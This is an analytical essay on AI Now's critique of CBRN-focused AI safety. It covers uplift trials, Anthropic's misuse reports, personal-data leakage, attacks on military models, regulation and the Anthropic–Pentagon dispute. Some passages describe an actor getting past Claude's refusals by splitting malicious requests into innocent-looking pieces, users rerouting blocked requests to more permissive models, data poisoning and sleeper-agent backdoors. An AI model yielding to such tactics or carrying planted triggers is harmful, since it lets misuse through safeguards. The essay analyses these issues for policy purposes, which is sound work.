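Anthropic introduced stricter CBRN safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because of its own trials of how much the model helped novices to acquire biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. Its table gives no significance test for either figure, and also lists a separate Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Numbers this small can justify caution but can't establish the size of the effect. Anthropic called the stricter safeguards precautionary.

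More recent trials also raise the question of what a model should be compared with. In 2026, the developer of a model called Beam ran a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, rather than with the internet, and reports no statistically significant result. A company deciding whether its release would increase the risk has good reason to use that comparison. But if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each increase in the help available to an attacker can look small while the total keeps growing.

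### From a test score to an attack

None of these trials measured anyone's ability to carry out an attack. The laboratory trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and the RAND exercise ended once participants had a plan. Past attacks also suggest that the remaining steps are hard. Mouton and colleagues note that only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years used a biological weapon, or about one in 5,800. The median death toll in those 36 attacks was zero.

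Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, provides the closest thing to evidence from real use. It describes five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that could also serve a weapons programme. In one, researchers asked for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute. Claude's classifier blocked the request, and the platform they were using later sent such requests to more permissive models. In another, a researcher worked with Claude on bird flu for weeks. The classifiers had restricted this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical.

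Anthropic did not say that any of the scientists meant harm. Experts disagreed about how to interpret the cases. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who oversaw biological defence, called them "chilling examples" of weapons developers using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the evidence whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. Scientists in a blocked country might hide their location because they want the best tools. Koblentz's reading fits the published facts better, since Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries that an outsider would need to check Weber's claim.

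The cases do show that skilled users matter too. A lack of bench skills held back most people in the laboratory trial, but a trained virologist already has those skills and might gain more from a model's help with analysis and design. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites work in which AI agents beat the median expert on several design and laboratory-automation tasks. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

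A biological attack made possible by AI is still "hypothetical", because nobody has documented one, but experiments have shown that AI makes people better at some of the work involved. The improvement is large and well measured for work done at a computer. For laboratory work, it was probably modest with the models of mid-2025 and is unknown for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Khlaaf's objection to the nuclear classifier

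Khlaaf has separately criticised a classifier that Anthropic developed with US government partners to screen conversations with Claude for signs of nuclear weapons work. According to AI Now Institute, she told *WIRED* in October 2025 that the promise behind it was both a magic trick and security theatre. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has none to block.

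If a model knows no secrets, its failure to reveal any is not evidence that the classifier works. That is a good point about testing but a weaker argument against having the classifier. The case for one is precautionary, like Anthropic's case for its wider CBRN safeguards, because models improve and a safeguard has to be in place before the ability it guards against. A model might also help without revealing anything classified, by explaining public physics or checking a calculation. Khlaaf's own 2024 paper argues that nobody can trace everything in a training set scraped from the web, which makes it hard to be sure that a model was never trained on a leaked document.

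The objection applies poorly to biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is in journals anyone can read. The best-scoring team in the RAND exercise found what it needed there. The computer trial is evidence that a model can still help when the information is already public, because the people without AI could use the whole internet and still did far worse. For a novice, finding and understanding the right paper is a large part of the difficulty.

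### Personal data inside the model

Claim 4 is that personal data in commercial models can help adversaries surveil and target people. The experiments Khlaaf and colleagues cite show only the first step, that training data can leak. Their main reference for recovering data from a model's outputs alone is a 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on diffusion models, which generate images. They also cite another 2023 study, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, that extracted training data on a large scale from language models, including commercial ones. Their evidence that "unlearning" can expose the data it was meant to remove is narrower than they imply. It comes from a study subtitled "Simple Models are Vulnerable", and applying it to a large foundation model is an inference.

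Building a target list takes much more than leaked fragments of training data. The list has to include the right people, identify them correctly, and usually give some idea of where they are now. A leaked fragment may be years out of date, and an attacker may be unable to choose whose data comes out.

By September 2026 there was good evidence that adversaries were using a commercial model for targeting, but in a different way. Anthropic reported that an actor linked to Iran had used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. The material included ship and aircraft identifiers and a list of American personnel taken from captions of public military photographs. Another Iran-linked actor had built a tool around Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. A third operation, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese government's interests, used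 Claude to sort messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and find Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to recruitment.

In these cases the users collected the personal data themselves and gave it to the model to organise. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone extracting it from Claude's training data. The cases therefore support the broad worry behind claim 4, that general-purpose models are useful for military intelligence and surveillance, much more strongly than they support the mechanism in the paper. Removing personal data from training sets would have done little to stop these users. Controls on who can use a model, and on the public data, would have more effect.

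The purpose is also clearer in the naval case than in any of the five biology cases. Anthropic could not tell whether the biologists wanted a weapon, but a handbook of recommendations for targeting a navy has an obvious purpose. The company did not report that anyone had used the handbooks in an attack. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations in either area, which weakens Anthropic's account of both.

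### Attacks on military models

Khlaaf and colleagues rely mostly on laboratory demonstrations for claim 5, that commercial models expose military systems to new attacks. Another study by Carlini and colleagues, for example, showed that an attacker could reliably get malicious examples into the huge web datasets that developers use for training. For "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, Khlaaf and colleagues cite a model posted on the sharing site Hugging Face. These examples show that the techniques work, but not that a planted behaviour would survive a military's own training and testing, or that an enemy could trigger it at a useful moment.

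The evidence that users can get round a model's restrictions is stronger, and now comes from real use as well as experiments. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian actor, but did less well when the actor split the work into innocent-looking pieces. In the computer trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Khlaaf and colleagues go too far in writing that it is "always possible" to construct attacks that work across all existing models, since no experiment on a sample of models could establish that. Still, a military would be unwise to depend on a commercial model's refusals. An enemy outside the network has a harder job than a customer, though, because it has to get its input to the model, for example in a document the system will read.

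The paper also warns that models could make conflicts worse. It cites a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which off-the-shelf models played out simulated conflicts and often made decisions that encouraged escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The study is a sound reason not to let a language model choose a country's next move, but it is weaker evidence about a headquarters where officers use a model to summarise reports. The false report about the Chinese ship nearly caused a confrontation through a factual error, without any model recommending force.

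### What counts as proof

Safety engineers normally plan for dangers that haven't happened yet. Much of the safety analysis for a nuclear plant covers accidents the plant has never had. Khlaaf and colleagues apply this reasoning to military models when they demand traceability on the basis of weaknesses shown in the laboratory. By the same reasoning, a large measured gain on biology tasks is enough to justify safeguards before anyone attempts an attack. If only documented attacks counted, biological uplift would be excluded, but so would data poisoning and the extraction of personal data for targeting.

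The uplift trials also come close to the "claim-oriented" method that the paper recommends. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and published a result that fell short of forecasters' expectation that AI would raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. Researchers could test claim 4 in a similar way by giving analysts the same public data about fictional people, letting half the analysts use a commercial model, and comparing how many people each group correctly identifies and locates. Anthropic has begun testing how well its models find people from fragmentary information and reports consistent progress. Those tests measure what the models can do, but researchers would still need a trial with a comparison group to establish how much the models add to an intelligence service's existing capabilities.

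## Whether one concern has crowded out the other

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the fixation on CBRN weapons had "occluded" a much-needed conversation about military AI. They could mean that lawmakers left military AI out of their rules, that the public stopped paying attention to it, or that companies talked up distant dangers to hide what they were selling. The text of a law can show that military AI was left out, but usually not why. Showing that the public lost interest because of CBRN weapons requires comparing how much attention military AI gets with and without that concern. Showing that companies deliberately distracted people requires evidence of their intent.

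### What the rules left out

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that almost no models passed this threshold, which was correct at the time. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the general threshold. At least one biological model, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, had used about ten times the compute of the lower threshold.

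The statement was soon out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had taken several times 10²⁶ operations. By then the threshold no longer mattered in federal policy, because President Trump had revoked the order on his first day in office.

Khlaaf and colleagues also argued that the threshold effectively exempted military uses from the order's reporting rules. The order's text contradicts this. It required developers to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-team tests, but not who used the finished model or for what. A threshold of zero would have made the developers of small targeting models file reports too, but those reports would not have had to include how often the models picked the wrong target.

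Military uses fell outside the order's scope. The order required the president's national security adviser to prepare a separate memorandum on military and intelligence AI, which the paper's account of the order omits. The order also dealt at length with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs, so concern about pathogens had not crowded out attention to present harms in general.

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, the same month the paper appeared. It assigned agencies to test models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, but its companion framework also covered the military's own use of AI. The framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people, and from circulating intelligence based solely on AI output without warning the reader. These rules address the kinds of failure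 that reporters later described in the Israeli phone-counting algorithm and the false report about the Chinese ship. The framework set no minimum accuracy, though, and the warning rule had either lapsed or was not applied in 2026, when an American analyst passed off a chatbot's mistake as an ordinary report.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 fits the paper's complaint better. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code of practice for those models, published in 2025, lists CBRN among the main risks that developers must assess. But the European Commission had already excluded military systems from its first draft in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so worry about chatbots and pathogens can hardly have caused the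 exclusion. The final text justifies it on the ground that national security and defence are largely the member states' responsibility.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight. A strike as deadly as the one in Minab would pass the 50-death threshold three times over, but the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Even if a court found the strike unlawful, a commander's approval would probably count as meaningful human oversight and keep it outside the definition. California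 also has little power over the federal armed forces.

| Document | CBRN | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Reports from developers of large models | Left to a separate memorandum |
| US memorandum and framework, 2024 | Government testing of models | Bans some uses and requires safeguards for others |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Risk assessment for the largest models | Excluded if the use is exclusively military |
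| California SB 53, 2025 | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Lawful federal activity excluded |
| Company safety frameworks, 2025 | Thresholds that trigger safeguards | No standard for targeting accuracy |

The omission is hardest to excuse in the companies' own frameworks, because a company can set a standard for its product without legal jurisdiction. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist control. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for CBRN and automated AI research. All three companies deal with military customers through usage policies and contracts, which govern what a customer may do with a model but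 don't set how accurate the model has to be.

Money could explain that gap as well as a preoccupation with pathogens could. OpenAI and Anthropic each won a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. The government was also aware of military AI and wanted more of it. Kevin Frazier pointed out on Lawfare that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan kept CBRN among its concerns even as it pursued AI dominance. The same plan called for the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

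### What happens to attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms as less concerning.

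In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. The second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, produced the only result that suggests distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after a correction for the number of hypotheses, this just missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.051). The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the 5% level would give three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

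In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines reliably made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but participants still rated immediate harms as likelier. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. That is a fair reading for individual opinion, but the experiments do not directly test AI Now's claim. The immediate harms were ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and Hoes and Gilardi do not mention military AI or isolate the effect of CBRN warnings. Participants could also give both dangers the highest rating, while a legislative committee has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also takes the result as evidence against distraction of individuals, but not of regulators or funders.

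The experiments also predate the alarm of September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ten days later CNN broke the story of the Chinese ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, argued that politicians and the press were too absorbed by imaginary doomsdays to notice a real near miss between nuclear powers. The timing fits this argument, but other outlets did pick up the story, and an audience already frightened of AI may have made it more newsworthy. A fair test would compare its coverage with that of a similar incident in a month with less alarm about AI.

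Extinction warnings may draw less attention away from military AI than Biddle assumes. *From catastrophic to concrete* found that they had not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rose when the message was about nearer harms such as lost jobs. Discussion of military AI also has its own dramatic distractions. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary for AI Frontiers, the strategist Peter W. Singer makes almost the same complaint as AI Now about a different fear, that AI will launch nuclear weapons. He cites the publicity for a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises.

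Governments discussed military AI while they were also worrying about CBRN misuse. The Netherlands hosted an international summit on military AI in February 2023, and South Korea hosted another in September 2024. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favour. But that resolution concerned weapons that attack without human approval, and most of the systems that trouble AI Now are decision support systems. If something drew diplomats' attention away from AI that recommends targets, concern about autonomous weapons is at least as likely a cause as concern about CBRN misuse.

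### Do the companies mean to distract?

Whittaker was already claiming that the distraction was deliberate before *Mind the Gap*. In June 2023 she described existential risk as a "ghost story" used to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore "AI war machines" while executives get rich.

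Many people in the companies seem to believe their own warnings, which is awkward for this view. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, put the odds of AI exterminating humanity at more than 10%. Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that such people are sincere and that this isn't just marketing, but adds that nobody else is obliged to believe them. Researchers' sincerity makes a coordinated plot less likely, though it doesn't settle what executives and lobbyists intend. Critics who allege a plot would need something like internal documents to prove it. Claims about motives should be falsifiable, which is the standard Khlaaf set for scientific claims in comments to CNN in September 2026, according to AI Now Institute.

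*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses a version of the accusation in which talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper counters that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear did not cause the investment. Critics would also have to show how extra investment distracts from present harms. The paper does accept, though, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

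AI Now has pressed this part of the argument hardest. According to an online summary of a September 2025 episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Khlaaf extended her charge that AI companies had redefined safety, arguing that their focus on hypothetical risks such as CBRN helps bring inaccurate models into high-risk settings. Her September 2026 opinion article in *Nature* compared AI with aviation and banking, where companies face independent oversight and meaningful penalties. In a comment for Biddle's article on the ship, she said AI companies wouldn't profit from acknowledging such problems.

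West makes a more specific version of the argument in AI Now Institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI*. She observes that OpenAI's calls for regulation always carry a qualifier, such as limiting rules to models above "a particular threshold", which excludes everything already on sale. Her point was strong while no commercial language model had reached 10²⁶ operations. The leading products have since passed that figure, so a law like SB 53 now applies to products people can buy, though it still doesn't govern how a military uses them.

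The companies also help the Pentagon decide which threats to worry about. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts that scheduled them to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". Her objection is persuasive even if the companies act in good faith, because a supplier is poorly placed to judge whether its customer should stop using its product.

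Competition with China seems more likely than fear of CBRN misuse to protect military AI from scrutiny. In AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Khlaaf says companies and politicians use the arms race to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications". Khlaaf and West had already described the arms race and existential risk together as a "pretense" for discarding old safety thresholds. The arms race gives a government a direct reason to deploy targeting software quickly, whereas fear of a pathogen does not and might even slow the release of the models that software depends on.

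### Replies from the safety field

People who work on catastrophic risk have responded to the general charge that their concerns distract from other harms, but not to *Mind the Gap* itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that concern about one danger usually feeds concern about others. He accepts that distraction does happen but, citing Hoes and Gilardi, thinks people should presume such claims false. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asked why anyone must choose between short-term and long-term risks, and complained that critics ignored the connections between them.

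*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can magnify other existential risks, for example by damaging a society's ability to respond to them. Wright (2026), in *Nuclear Experts Offer China and US Solutions for AI Risks*, notes that a Brookings Institution report on human control of military AI addresses much the same worry as the extinction warnings, that people are handing critical systems to AI agents they can neither understand nor control. An army that learned to test an agent before trusting it would reduce both the harms of military AI and the risk of extinction.

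Price's title points to another reply, that a bigger possible disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. If AI added a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, more than many wars cause. This is a good reason to take CBRN seriously without waiting for an attack. But no uplift trial has measured that probability, and a tenfold error in it changes the expected toll tenfold. The reply also concerns which danger should come first. It doesn't justify leaving targeting out altogether, since a rule on the accuracy of targeting software would take little away from the defence against pandemics.

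Safety researchers also point to their own work on military AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that human control over warfare is "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), which examines decision support systems and the ways commanders can misuse them. The paper came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which was founded with money from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. Money from people worried about AI catastrophe therefore paid for research on the systems that concern AI Now. However, a few researchers don't represent a whole field, and a company can still leave a problem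 they study out of its safety framework.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

There is also a practical case for putting CBRN first, because a company can block a stranger who asks about pathogens but has much less power over an army. In 2026, for example, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked the company's "woke AI", and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One day later, the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran (WBUR, 2026).

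Courts have split over the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

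The dispute is hard to reconcile with deliberate distraction, because a company that wanted to hide its military work would not have started a public fight about it with its customer. Anthropic also remained aware of military uses after years of attention to CBRN, and the dispute put those uses on front pages for months.

Khlaaf still thinks the quarrel hid the real problem. In a statement on AI Now's site, she called Anthropic's position "safety theater" and wrote that the focus on one company's red lines was "papering over" the inaccuracy of generative AI. She noted that Anthropic had itself put forward proposals for autonomous drone swarms. The journalist Karen Hao said on Science Friday that Anthropic's chief executive objects to autonomous weapons that rely on today's Claude, but not to autonomous weapons in principle.

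Khlaaf is right about the red lines. Neither would have kept Claude out of targeting in Iran, because officers formally approved the strikes and the people under surveillance were not Americans. Anthropic was contesting uses that the Pentagon might want later, while consenting to the use that AI Now considers most dangerous. That use went ahead because Anthropic and the Pentagon both treated a person's approval as enough of a safeguard, not because of the focus on CBRN.

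In arguing for separation, Khlaaf and colleagues had warned that an army cannot fully trust a commercial model whose contents someone else controls, and the majority in the appeals ruling accepted a version of that worry. But the Pentagon feared limits set by the supplier rather than the enemy tampering that concerned Khlaaf and colleagues. If the ruling survives, a supplier that insisted on a minimum accuracy for targeting could face the same designation, so any such standard would probably have to come from Congress or the Pentagon itself.
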